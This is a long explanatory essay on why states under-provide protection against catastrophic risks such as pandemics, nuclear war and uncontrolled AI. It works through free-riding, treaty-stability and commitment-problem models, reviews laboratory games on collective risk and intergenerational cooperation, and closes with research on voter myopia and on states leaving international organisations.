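# International cooperation on catastrophic risks under nationalism and short time horizons

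## Why states under-supply protection against catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is one that could harm a large share of humanity or of the world economy, or even cause human extinction. Commonly cited examples are nuclear war, pandemics, ozone layer loss, a large asteroid impact and advanced artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control. Protection against any of these is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it. For example, a telescope that spots a dangerous asteroid in time also protects people whose governments did not help fund it.

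States have tried many times to provide such protection together. Bess (2022), in *The International Dimension*, reviews climate treaties, arms control deals, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons and the 1972 convention against biological weapons, and judges that all of them fell far short of what was needed. Bess thinks the main obstacle each time was that every nation kept fending for itself. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 officials and other specialists in AI or biotechnology policy and found widespread doubt that existing arrangements would cope. Several thought better systems would appear only after a sizeable disaster. An official who led on health security at the United Nations told them in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The researchers found their interviewees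 through their own contacts, so the sample may not represent informed opinion more widely. Still, the interviews raise the question of why governments that accept the danger, and would all gain from reducing it, do less than their own officials think necessary.

### A measure worth five times its price

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $50 trillion. It saves the world an expected $50 billion a year, but a country would pay for it alone only if its own share of that saving exceeded $10 billion. A country that would bear 25% of the loss would save $12.5 billion a year, so it would pay the whole bill and still come out $2.5 billion ahead. If the loss instead fell evenly on twenty-five countries, each would bear 4% of it and save only $2 billion a year, so none would pay for the measure alone.

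A large country may benefit enough to pay for some protection alone, but it will buy less than is worthwhile for the world. Suppose a further $10 billion a year would remove another 0.03% of yearly risk. That is worth $15 billion to the world but only $3.75 billion to the large country, so that country stops at the first measure. The other countries get $37.5 billion a year of protection from that measure and leave the large country to pay for it. Economists call this free riding on a public good.

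The obvious remedy is a treaty that shares the cost, but countries can still free ride by staying out of it. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) uses a model in which each country chooses how much effort to make, benefits from every country's effort, and faces a cost that rises with the square of its own effort. Treaty members choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. When a country joins, the existing members increase their effort because they now count its benefit too. Outsiders gain from this extra effort without sharing its cost, so staying outside becomes more attractive as the treaty grows.

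In the model, if all countries are alike, the largest treaty that no member wants to leave has three members, however many countries there are. With ten countries, total effort is 10 units with no treaty, 16 with the three-member treaty, and 100 if all ten join. Real treaties often have far more than three members. Either the model leaves out something important, such as trade penalties or reputation, or many of those members promised little beyond what they would have done anyway.

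### What a four-year government counts

Protection often starts later than the spending, because laboratories, stockpiles and sensor networks take years to build. The example so far has assumed no delay, so this version keeps the same figures but has payments begin now and protection only in year six.

| Years counted | Total cost | Benefit to the country bearing 25% | Benefit to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
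| 4 | $40 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | $100 billion | $62.5 billion | $250 billion |
| 25 | $250 billion | $250 billion | $1,000 billion |

A decision-maker's time horizon is how far ahead it counts costs and benefits. A government with a four-year horizon counts $40 billion in costs and no benefits. The large country, which would have paid alone when protection was immediate, now refuses, and it would need a 25-year horizon to break even. Free riding doesn't explain this refusal, because a single world government with a four-year horizon would refuse too, even though the world's benefits would exceed the cost by the end of year seven.

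These calculations ignore discounting, which would make the wait longer. They also assume that a short horizon means ignoring everything after year four, which is surely too strong. Parties expect to outlive their leaders, leaders care about how they will be remembered, and voters may reward some foresight. Researchers have used experiments and studies of elections to try to measure how much voters reward it.

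### Nationalism, populism and sovereigntist politics

A narrow view of the national interest is enough to produce everything above. Each government in the example counts only its own share, and none is hostile to foreigners or to treaties. Three kinds of politics differ from this ordinary self-interest and from one another. Nationalism puts the nation's interests and identity first. Populism sets "the people" against a corrupt elite, and it often goes with nationalism but is distinct from it. Sovereigntist politics treats national control over decisions as a value in itself and resists binding international commitments.

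Nationalist, sovereigntist and populist governments can respond differently to the same treaty. Suppose that a treaty shares the $10 billion cost in proportion to the loss each country would bear. The country with 25% now pays $2.5 billion for a benefit of $12.5 billion, a net gain of $10 billion, compared with $2.5 billion if it paid the whole cost alone. A nationalist government can sign this treaty because the nation gains from it. A sovereigntist government may refuse, and will prefer to pay the whole cost itself if it values its freedom of action at more than $7.5 billion a year. It is no less worried about the catastrophe, and its choice is rational by its own standards. Defenders of sovereigntism argue that people who live under a rule should be able to vote out whoever made it, and that a treaty that is hard to leave allows one government to bind later voters. A populist government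 could accept or reject the treaty, depending on whether it portrays the domestic industry or the foreign institution as the elite.

Sovereigntists therefore tend to care a lot about a treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. An easy exit makes a treaty easier to sign. It also makes each party's promise worth less to the others, and the theory of repeated games gives some idea of how much less.

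### Keeping a promise across elections

No court can force two governments to keep an agreement, so each must find it worth keeping. Theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each side either keeps the agreement or cheats. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point instead of 3.

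The two players can sustain cooperation if the game is repeated. Suppose both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each keeps the agreement until anyone cheats and then cheats forever. Once cooperation has collapsed, each side gets 1 per round. Compared with that baseline, keeping the deal brings 2 extra in every round it lasts, while cheating brings 4 extra, once. If a player values each round at *w* times the one before it, the stream of 2s is worth 2/(1 − *w*). This matches the 4 from cheating only if *w* is at least 0.5, so cooperation needs at least that weight. The weight that expected later dealings carry in a present decision is called the shadow of the future.

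If each round is a term of office and a government gives the next term a weight of 0.9, cooperation holds easily as long as successors are certain to keep the deal. If a successor might leave, and leaving ends cooperation for both sides, the 0.9 must be multiplied by the chance that the successor stays in. With a chance of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.45 and keeping the deal is worth about 3.6, less than the 4 from cheating. Cooperation then fails today, even though both current governments like the deal, because of what a successor may do after the next election. With a chance of 0.8, the weight is 0.72, keeping the deal is worth about 7.1, and cooperation holds. The break-even chance is roughly 56%.

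If both countries change governments, both successors have to stay in the deal. If each successor is 80% likely to stay, independently of the other, the weight is 0.58 and the deal barely survives. At 70% each, the weight is 0.44 and the deal fails, even though either country on its own would have looked dependable enough.

This arithmetic simplifies the politics. It leaves out what a defecting successor might gain in its first term from a partner that is still cooperating, and in a treaty with many members, one exit need not end cooperation among the rest. But the idea that elections make states give less weight to future payoffs has respectable support. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) suggests that leaders' personal impatience probably explains little of the variation between states, and lists unstable governments, elections and domestic pressure to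 renege among the things that make states discount the future. These are hard to measure. One study of interwar monetary cooperation, cited by Fearon, used government instability as a proxy for the domestic time horizon, a factor expected to explain only a small part of what happened.

### Why patience can delay a deal

Fearon's main argument is that states have to agree on a treaty's terms before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always many ways to write one. Patient states can therefore have trouble cooperating even if a long shadow of the future makes their agreements hold.

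The model has two phases. In the first, two states prefer different deals, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out for its preferred deal, though the delay hurts both, until one gives in. In the second phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the rewards for cooperation. Both states again use grim trigger, but a state that cheats benefits until the other finds out, which takes a while.

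For the second phase, Fearon derives a condition that each state must meet if the deal is to hold:

*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

Here *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future (a low *r* means a long shadow of the future), Δ is the time it takes to detect cheating, *a* is the gain from cheating while the other side cooperates, *c* is what the state loses without cooperation, and *z* is what it gets from the deal. Cooperation is easier to sustain when states are patient and cheating is detected quickly. Lopsided deals are fragile because the state with the small *z* is the first to be tempted to cheat. Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, can shorten Δ. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its soil in the 1950s, but once satellites could count missiles in the early 1960s, serious bargaining over missile limits became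 possible without inspections.

In the first phase patience works the other way. The prize for outlasting the other side is the difference between the better and the worse deal, year after year for as long as the treaty lasts, and a patient state sets a high value on that. It also loses little by waiting. If the two do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

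where *x* and *y* are the two deals as the first state values them and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs of going without. In Fearon's numerical case, winning the argument is 20% better than giving in and both sides discount by 10% a year. The average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 5% it would be two years, and at 1% it would be ten.

Fearon reads the arms race of the 1950s as a contest of this kind. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued in a memorandum of June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American arms output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. He seems much more to have been holding out for better terms than to have seen nothing to agree on. Border disputes, where any settlement should last for generations, often drag on for decades, while central banks quickly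 agree on joint currency interventions. Fearon admits that this comparison is loose, since borders and exchange rates differ in many other ways. The theory's prediction is also less certain once states can offer any compromise between the two deals, because whether patience causes delay then depends on what each side knows about the other. When many states negotiate, the fear that the others will go ahead without it can also push a stubborn state to settle.

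For catastrophic risks, the bargaining and enforcement phases conflict seriously. A government that expects its successor to abandon the treaty has little reason to bargain hard over the terms or to honour them. If it expects the treaty to bind for fifty years, it has good reason to honour it, but will first fight over every clause. When no version looks enforceable, the model predicts vague declarations, talks about how to make monitoring possible, or no talks at all.

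### When one side is about to become stronger

Grim trigger works only if a breakdown would leave the cheater worse off. In the game above, each side keeps the deal because it would get only 1 per round after a breakdown. If one state is growing so strong that it would get 2 instead, it must give the future a weight of at least two thirds to keep the deal, up from 0.5. If it would get 3, no weight below 1 is enough. Fearon also notes that the threat of retaliation fails when today's dealings shift the balance of power so far that the injured party can no longer retaliate effectively.

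States face a commitment problem when a deal both would like fails because they can foresee that one of them will later be able and willing to break it. The idea comes from the study of war. Fighting is destructive, so some peaceful division should always leave both sides better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that the absence of a world government does not by itself explain why states fail to reach such a division. Their inability to make promises that the other side can rely on is a better explanation.

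*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general condition. In a hypothetical example, two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it. The rising state would have a 40% chance of winning a war now, but a 70% chance next year. Both states give later years enough weight that the first year hardly matters.

If the declining state attacks now, it expects 60% of the 0.8 that war would leave, or 0.48 a year. If it waits, the rising state can insist on what it could then win by force, which is 70% of 0.8, or 0.56. That would leave the declining state only 0.44, so it attacks. An even split would give each state 0.5, which is better for both than war today, but the rising state would have no reason to stick to it next year. If the rising state's chances of winning rose only to 60%, the declining state would get 0.52 by waiting, and peace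 would hold. In Powell's general form, bargaining breaks down when power shifts between periods by more than the whole surplus that peace would save.

The same difficulty affects bargains over catastrophic risk, though few of these disputes are likely to end in a preventive war. A country asked to restrain itself now in return for a share of later benefits has to consider whether the other side will still need its goodwill by then. In the extreme case, power is so concentrated that one state, firm or group can act without the consent of the rest, and they cannot check it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to the period before one state builds AI that far outperforms the best people, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

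### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty about who will be strong may make agreement easier. Parties are behind a veil of uncertainty when they do not yet know whether a rule will help or hurt them. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) brought this idea into the study of international bargaining and distinguished it from John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance. Rawls imagined people who do not know their own place in society, whereas states behind a veil of uncertainty know who they are but cannot predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. That prediction becomes harder the more general a rule is and the longer it will last. A government that cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt it has a selfish reason to want the rule to be fair.

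The clearest formal result comes from a three-country model that Na and Shin published in 1998 and Finus and Pintassilgo later extended. It uses the treaty game described earlier, except that a unit of protection is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Before the countries learn which value is theirs, each expects 2. A treaty of all three then gives each an expected 18, and leaving would also give a country 18. Once the values are known, the treaty gives the three countries 0, 18 and 36. The first would get 10.5 by leaving, so it leaves. The second then does slightly better alone than in a treaty of two, so cooperation collapses. The combined payoff falls from 54 to 29.

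A small change in what governments know has a large effect here, but the result depends on several conditions. Behind the veil each country is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, and the treaty holds only because the model assumes that an indifferent country stays. Finus and Pintassilgo find that the advantage of ignorance also depends on countries being unsure who will gain. When countries are unsure only how large the common benefit is, the stable treaty is the same size whether or not they know this, and knowing it helps them choose the right effort. They also find that if winners can compensate losers, then with ten or more countries the total payoff is higher when everyone knows the shares in advance, because differences between countries create gains from trade.

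The model does not address a harder problem. A veil of uncertainty about which state will be strong helps states sign an agreement, but once the veil lifts, the strong state may have reason to break its word, so the commitment problem remains. An early agreement therefore also has to help keep states committed. It might make cheating easier to detect, give states more to lose by leaving, or slow the shift in power itself. Shared infrastructure, meaning jointly run facilities such as sensor networks or laboratories on which several states depend, could in principle do some of each.

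International cooperation might also change what governments expect and want. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes regimes as principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge. Some scholars go further and argue that the national interest itself changes. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay by a doctoral student in international relations, points out that the great powers of the nineteenth century often saw their colonies as integral to the national interest, and that few states would say so now. It also says the moral taboo against chemical weapons led to a treaty that changed how states saw those weapons.

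### Two questions for any case

National interest and short horizons sometimes prevent an agreement. They may also affect who pays, how long negotiations last, how much the parties promise and how easily a later government can withdraw. But in a case like that of the country bearing 25% of the loss, self-interest may be the reason the protection gets built.

It is harder to tell whether anything set up early changed later behaviour, because a treaty that everyone obeys may have required only what its members would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whose argument Fearon discusses, hold that states promise only as much as they expect they can enforce. If so, a good record of compliance is weak evidence that a treaty changed behaviour. Better evidence would be a government that kept to an early rule after the rule had begun to hurt it, or after the government had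 become strong enough to ignore the other members.

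## Experiments and voting data on short time horizons

The theory of repeated bargaining is hard to test on real treaties because historians can rarely tell how far ahead a government was looking. In laboratory games played for real money, experimenters can set the time horizon, the size of the danger and the rules. The sums are small and many of the players are students, but the games can separate causes that occur together in diplomacy.

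### Filling a common fund

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later researchers have adapted. Six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without seeing what the others are putting in. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have held back. If it falls short, they lose all of it with a probability that the experimenters set at 90%, 50% or 10% and announce at the start.

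A fair share is €20, so a player who pays it in a successful group keeps the other €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. At 10%, the whole group did better by giving up, so those failures are not evidence of free riding. The failures at 90% are more troubling because half the groups missed the target, mostly by a small margin, even though success was worth far more to every player than failure.

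Those players could not talk to one another. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a close variant in Australia, using dollars instead of euros. Groups that failed were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money. Before rounds one and six, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. These announcements were not binding, but nine of ten groups reached $120. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, though other work also suggests that talking helps. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which the software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing. The players who had kept their money continued to give less, and groups succeeded much more often when those players could pledge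 to make up the difference.

Other recent experiments had mixed results. *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, published in 2025, used the same target of 120 and the same choices of 0, 2 or 4. Average contributions were just above the target in all three conditions, although some groups may still have failed. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, from January 2026, gave players unequal starting sums in a different threshold game and found lower success rates, particularly in the early rounds, when many groups gave too much or too little. States differ in wealth far more than the players in any of these games, so results from games with equal players may overstate how well states would cooperate.

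### A danger line nobody can locate

Players in the original game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, withheld this information from some groups. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

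With a known threshold, a player who expects the other nine to buy 15 chips each has a strong reason to buy 15 too, because doing so costs €6 and prevents a loss of €15. For other groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had paid. Within that range, each additional expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip's ordinary benefit brings the total to €0.20. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gains only €0.20, so a selfish player won't buy it.

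Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

| What players knew | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
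| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but when the threshold was uncertain, players proposed and pledged more, then bought about half of what they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where governments agreed on a limit of 2°C and then offered cuts too small to meet it. Two of the games with a known threshold also failed, each because one player broke a pledge.

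Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how narrow the range must be for groups to succeed. Every group still failed when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but four of ten succeeded when it lay between 145 and 155. Those groups knew the range from the start, whereas real warnings arrive partway through. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore told some of their 240 participants that the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, then unexpectedly narrowed the range in round six.

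Three of ten groups gave enough to meet a $120 threshold when they had no warning, four did when a warning narrowed the range of possible thresholds to $84–156, and seven did when it narrowed the range to $108–132. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise in successes from three to seven could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the more precise warning reached $132, the total that guaranteed safety, which required an average of $22 per person.

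### Rewards that come late or go to someone else

In all these games, players learn within the hour whether they have saved their money. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) delayed the reward in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Groups of six again tried to raise €120, and players kept what they did not contribute. A group that reached the target earned a further €45 per member, while a group that fell short would very probably lose this bonus. Some groups would receive the bonus the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the experimenters would spend it on planting trees, whose benefits would come over decades and go mostly to other people.

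Seven of ten groups succeeded when the bonus came the next day, compared with four of eleven when it came seven weeks later and none of eleven when it paid for planting trees instead. The difference between the first two results could be chance. The tree-planting result is too large a drop to be chance, but it could reflect either the long delay or the fact that those players never received the money themselves. A player who cared only about personal earnings had no reason to contribute. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people give little to benefit strangers in the future than that they are impatient about their own rewards.

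Jochem Marotzke, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Society press release *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection would work only if the people making the effort also got a material benefit soon, for instance from exporting clean technology. Jacquet's own account on Edge, *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation*, adds that the groups would probably have cooperated more if the design had allowed for punishment or reputation. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, found that prompting people to consider how they want to be remembered weakened their tendency to neglect later generations. Leaders who care about their place in history may have a stronger legacy motive than students do.

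### Leaving something for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues had successive groups of players represent generations. Groups of five online workers shared a pool of 100 units that they could turn into cash, and each player could take between 0 and 20 units. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled and the next group faced the same choice. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another followed. Later players could not reward restraint or punish greed, so a selfish player would take 20.

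In the basic version, 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second group arrived full. Two survived to the third group and none to the fourth. A rough calculation shows why a minority could do so much damage. If each player has a 68% chance of taking exactly 10 units and otherwise takes 20, the chance that all five take 10 is only 15%.

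In another version, players voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone in the group then had to take the median proposal. Three restrained players could therefore overrule two greedy ones. If 68% of players were restrained, as before, a group would have an 81% chance of including at least three. Voting also raised the share of restrained players to 88%, which lifts that chance to almost 99%, and all 20 pools survived throughout. Hauser and colleagues think the binding vote reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did too. Its success still depended on the players' goodwill, because five selfish players would have voted to empty the pool.

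In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the game with 415 online workers and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups left the pool intact 17% of the time without voting and 88% with it. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, groups with voting still left the pool intact 85% of the time.

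The researchers then used simulations to estimate how much of this came from the median rule alone. With a known limit, applying the rule to the choices of people who had not voted raised the success rate from 19% to 33%, compared with 90% under real voting. Most of the gain therefore came from people proposing less once they knew that everyone would have to follow the result. With an uncertain limit, the median rule alone accounted for more of the gain, raising the success rate from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% under real voting.

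Hauser and colleagues also tested a vote that bound only part of each group. Three of the five players had to take the median of their own three proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked. If the three took 10 units each, the other two had to stay within 20 between them to keep the group within its limit of 50, and one greedy player could easily break it. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under the partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. The researchers compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997.

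Sovereign states start out like the two outsiders, since a majority of other states can't bind them without their consent. The experiment doesn't test whether states would consent, because the experimenters imposed the vote and no player could refuse to take part. A sovereigntist could accept every result and still object to being outvoted by foreign governments. The game is good evidence that a rule binding everyone protects the pool, but it doesn't show how states would come to adopt one.

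### When a longer future makes things worse

Powell's commitment problem gives a reason to doubt that more concern for the future always helps, because a declining state may prefer to fight while it is still strong. Tingley tested this idea on 72 students in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011).

Two players divide a resource worth 1 in each round. Player A makes an offer, and player B accepts it or forces a lottery that costs each of them 0.2 and gives the winner everything from then on. A has a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round onwards. Half the students played with a 30% chance that each round would lead to another, and half with a 70% chance.

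When the chance of continuing is 70%, a pair can expect about 3.3 rounds. If B fights at once, it has a 70% chance of winning the resource in every round, which is worth about 2.1 after the cost of the lottery. If A instead offers B the entire resource in the first round, B gets 1 in that round but only 0.24 in each later round, when A will use its new strength. That totals about 1.6, so no first offer is generous enough and B should fight. When the chance of continuing is only 30%, fighting is worth 0.8, and B should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

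Once the students had some practice, they rejected 63% of first offers in the game with the longer future and 51% in the shorter one. That difference is weak evidence (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). Among offers of 0.7 or more, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast, they rejected 61% in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. The students' behavior was still far from the theory's prediction that every first offer fails in the longer game and none in the shorter one, partly because offers in the shorter game averaged only 0.63, below the minimum B should accept.

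Tingley left it to later work to test whether talking or a joint institution could reduce these costly rejections. The result qualifies the usual advice to lengthen time horizons. Longer horizons help when two sides are tempted to cheat on a stable deal, but they can make conflict more likely when one side expects to become weaker.

### From students to governments

Nobody in these games faces a catastrophe. A player in Milinski and colleagues' game could lose at most €40, and the online workers in Balmford and colleagues' study could earn a bonus of at most $1. The success rates also depend on details such as group size and the price of a chip, so the success of nine groups in ten in Australia doesn't predict how many climate treaties will work. Comparisons between conditions are more useful. If hiding the threshold ruins cooperation among people in otherwise identical situations, it is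 reasonable to expect that it would also make cooperation harder for governments, though perhaps by a different amount.

Governments also act for other people, so a minister who agrees to a costly cut has to defend it at home, unlike a player who gives up €2. Balmford and colleagues note that democratic methods can backfire in such games when players elect representatives to decide for them, which is closer to how states negotiate than a direct vote is. But governments also have tools that most of these experiments leave out, such as trade penalties, inspections and reputations built up over decades.

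Officials may also behave differently from students. *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2015) reports that policy elites tend to be more patient, more strategic and more cooperative than the students who usually take part in experiments. This should make them better at filling a common fund, but it could make them quicker to fight in a game like Tingley's.

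### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county-level results in American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain in votes, although the researchers estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. A government that cared only about votes would therefore favour relief over preparedness.

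Short-sightedness is only one possible explanation. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which rational voters produce much the same pattern. Voters can easily see that relief is necessary after a flood, but beforehand they have trouble telling whether spending on prevention addresses a real danger or serves a politician's private interests. Relief also tends to reach households directly, while preparedness money often goes to public works, so voters may be rewarding money they receive themselves rather than quick benefits. The distinction matters for policy because a trusted independent assessment of the danger might sway voters who lack information, but impatient voters would probably ignore it.

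Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for income, education and corruption. This correlation can't show that voting caused the difference, but it weakens the argument that elections inevitably make governments neglect the future.

### Patient officials and doubtful promises

Voters rarely judge a treaty clause by clause, so the time horizons of the officials who negotiate and advise on it also matter. Hafner-Burton and colleagues surveyed 95 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, trade officials and business executives, with an average of 22 years' experience. Each read about a proposed trade agreement and estimated how likely they would be to join it. A random half saw an agreement with a mechanism that promptly punished violators, while the rest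 saw one with no formal penalty. The researchers then told everyone there was a 50% chance that their own country would be unable to comply, and asked again.

At first, 64% of respondents put their chance of joining above 60%. After the news, 37% did. The average fall was about 15 percentage points. It was only about 3 points larger when the treaty had an enforcement mechanism, a difference that could be due to chance. In related work, the same researchers found that enforcement made these officials more willing to join. The sample may have been too small to detect a moderate deterrent effect. Respondents also all read a reminder that a broken promise could damage the country's credibility, which may have made formal penalties seem less important.

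The researchers measured patience by offering respondents 20 choices between $100 in about a month and a larger sum a month later. They estimated that the most patient respondents lowered their chance of joining by about 11 points more than the least patient. This finding is a correlation, since the researchers could not assign patience at random, and the treaty concerned trade rather than catastrophe. But it is consistent with the idea that when officials expect a later government to abandon a deal, those who care most about the long run may be the ones who advise against signing it.

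## Nationalism and exits from international organisations

Officials who expect a partner to abandon a treaty have reason to promise less themselves, so it matters how often and why states leave international organisations. Commentators often blame exits on nationalism and count each one as a loss, but sovereigntists think an international commitment is legitimate partly because states can leave it.

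### The case for being able to leave

Much of the sovereigntist argument concerns accountability, since voters cannot remove the staff of an international secretariat or the foreign governments that outvoted their own. Sovereigntists also worry that international bodies may grow beyond what their founders agreed, and others share this worry. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Global Governance under Populism*, observe that member states often refuse to let organisations gather their own information, partly because they fear the organisations would use that power to expand their missions.

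A country's consent to a treaty also weakens over time, as its electorate changes. The US Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, when many of today's voters were children or not yet born. If no later government could leave, that vote would bind those voters indefinitely.

Sovereigntists also object to how costs are shared. The United States has normally paid about 22% of the UNFCCC's core budget, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required no emission cuts from China or India. They also doubt that other countries will do their part. Global emissions have kept rising under the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which countries choose their own pledges, so a country may make deep cuts that others don't match.

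Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, made several of these complaints in a January 2026 statement, quoted by the Associated Press in *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). He called the bodies on a long list wasteful and badly managed, accused some of serving outsiders whose aims conflict with American ones, and described others as a danger to national sovereignty. Some defenders of withdrawal add that leaving can do the organisation good. An essay in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, says that after the United States left the UN Human Rights Council in 2018, northern European governments realised that they would have to take old American complaints about the council's agenda seriously if they wanted the United States back.

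The accountability argument is weakest where harm crosses borders. National elections make a government answer to its own voters, but people abroad harmed by its emissions or laboratory accidents can't vote it out. A sovereigntist can reply that those people's own governments should bargain for them, but treaties are how governments do that bargaining. The fear of being outvoted also has little force in the UN climate talks, which run on consensus or close to it, though it has more force against bodies in which a majority can bind the rest. The United States has produced nearly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, so its 22% share of the convention's budget doesn't look wildly unfair.

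Distrust of partners is a harder argument to rebut, since players in the laboratory games sometimes bought only half of what they had pledged. But it supports verification at least as well as it supports leaving, and a state that leaves gives up its vote on the reporting rules that might expose cheating.

### A century of departures

If sovereigntist feeling drove most exits, nationalist governments should leave more often than others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) tested this in *Exit from International Organizations*, using cases going back to 1914. No central register of membership changes exists, so they searched news archives and filled gaps from organisations' own records. They counted only formal organisations, which are founded by treaty and have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

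Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 488 exits across 534 organisations and 198 countries, of which 387 were voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 and the rest were suspensions. In a policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they point out that this is only three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and that the rate has not been rising. About 90% of threats to leave are not carried out. About half of the states that leave later return, sometimes more than once. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

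Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain this pattern by treating exit as a bargaining tactic. A dissatisfied state first argues and votes, then threatens to leave, and leaves only if the threat fails. In 2018 Donald Trump threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets countries' terms for delivering one another's mail. The other members agreed to lower costs for the United States, and Trump withdrew the threat before the waiting period ran out.

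States were more likely to leave international organisations when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when their power was declining. A declining state expects to bargain from a weaker position later, so it has reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait. The declining state in Powell's model fights early for a similar reason.

Populism and nationalism did not systematically predict withdrawal from international organisations. Populist and nationalist governments are common and exits are rare, so most of these governments stay in nearly all the organisations they belong to. Some exits have more ordinary motives, such as saving money. Canada left three organisations in the early 2010s after passing an austerity budget.

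Researchers disagree about whether organisations with more authority lose more members, as we would expect if resentment of foreign authority led states to withdraw. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites work by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild that found more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority, and work by Dijkstra and Ghassim that found no relationship. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found no relationship in their own tests.

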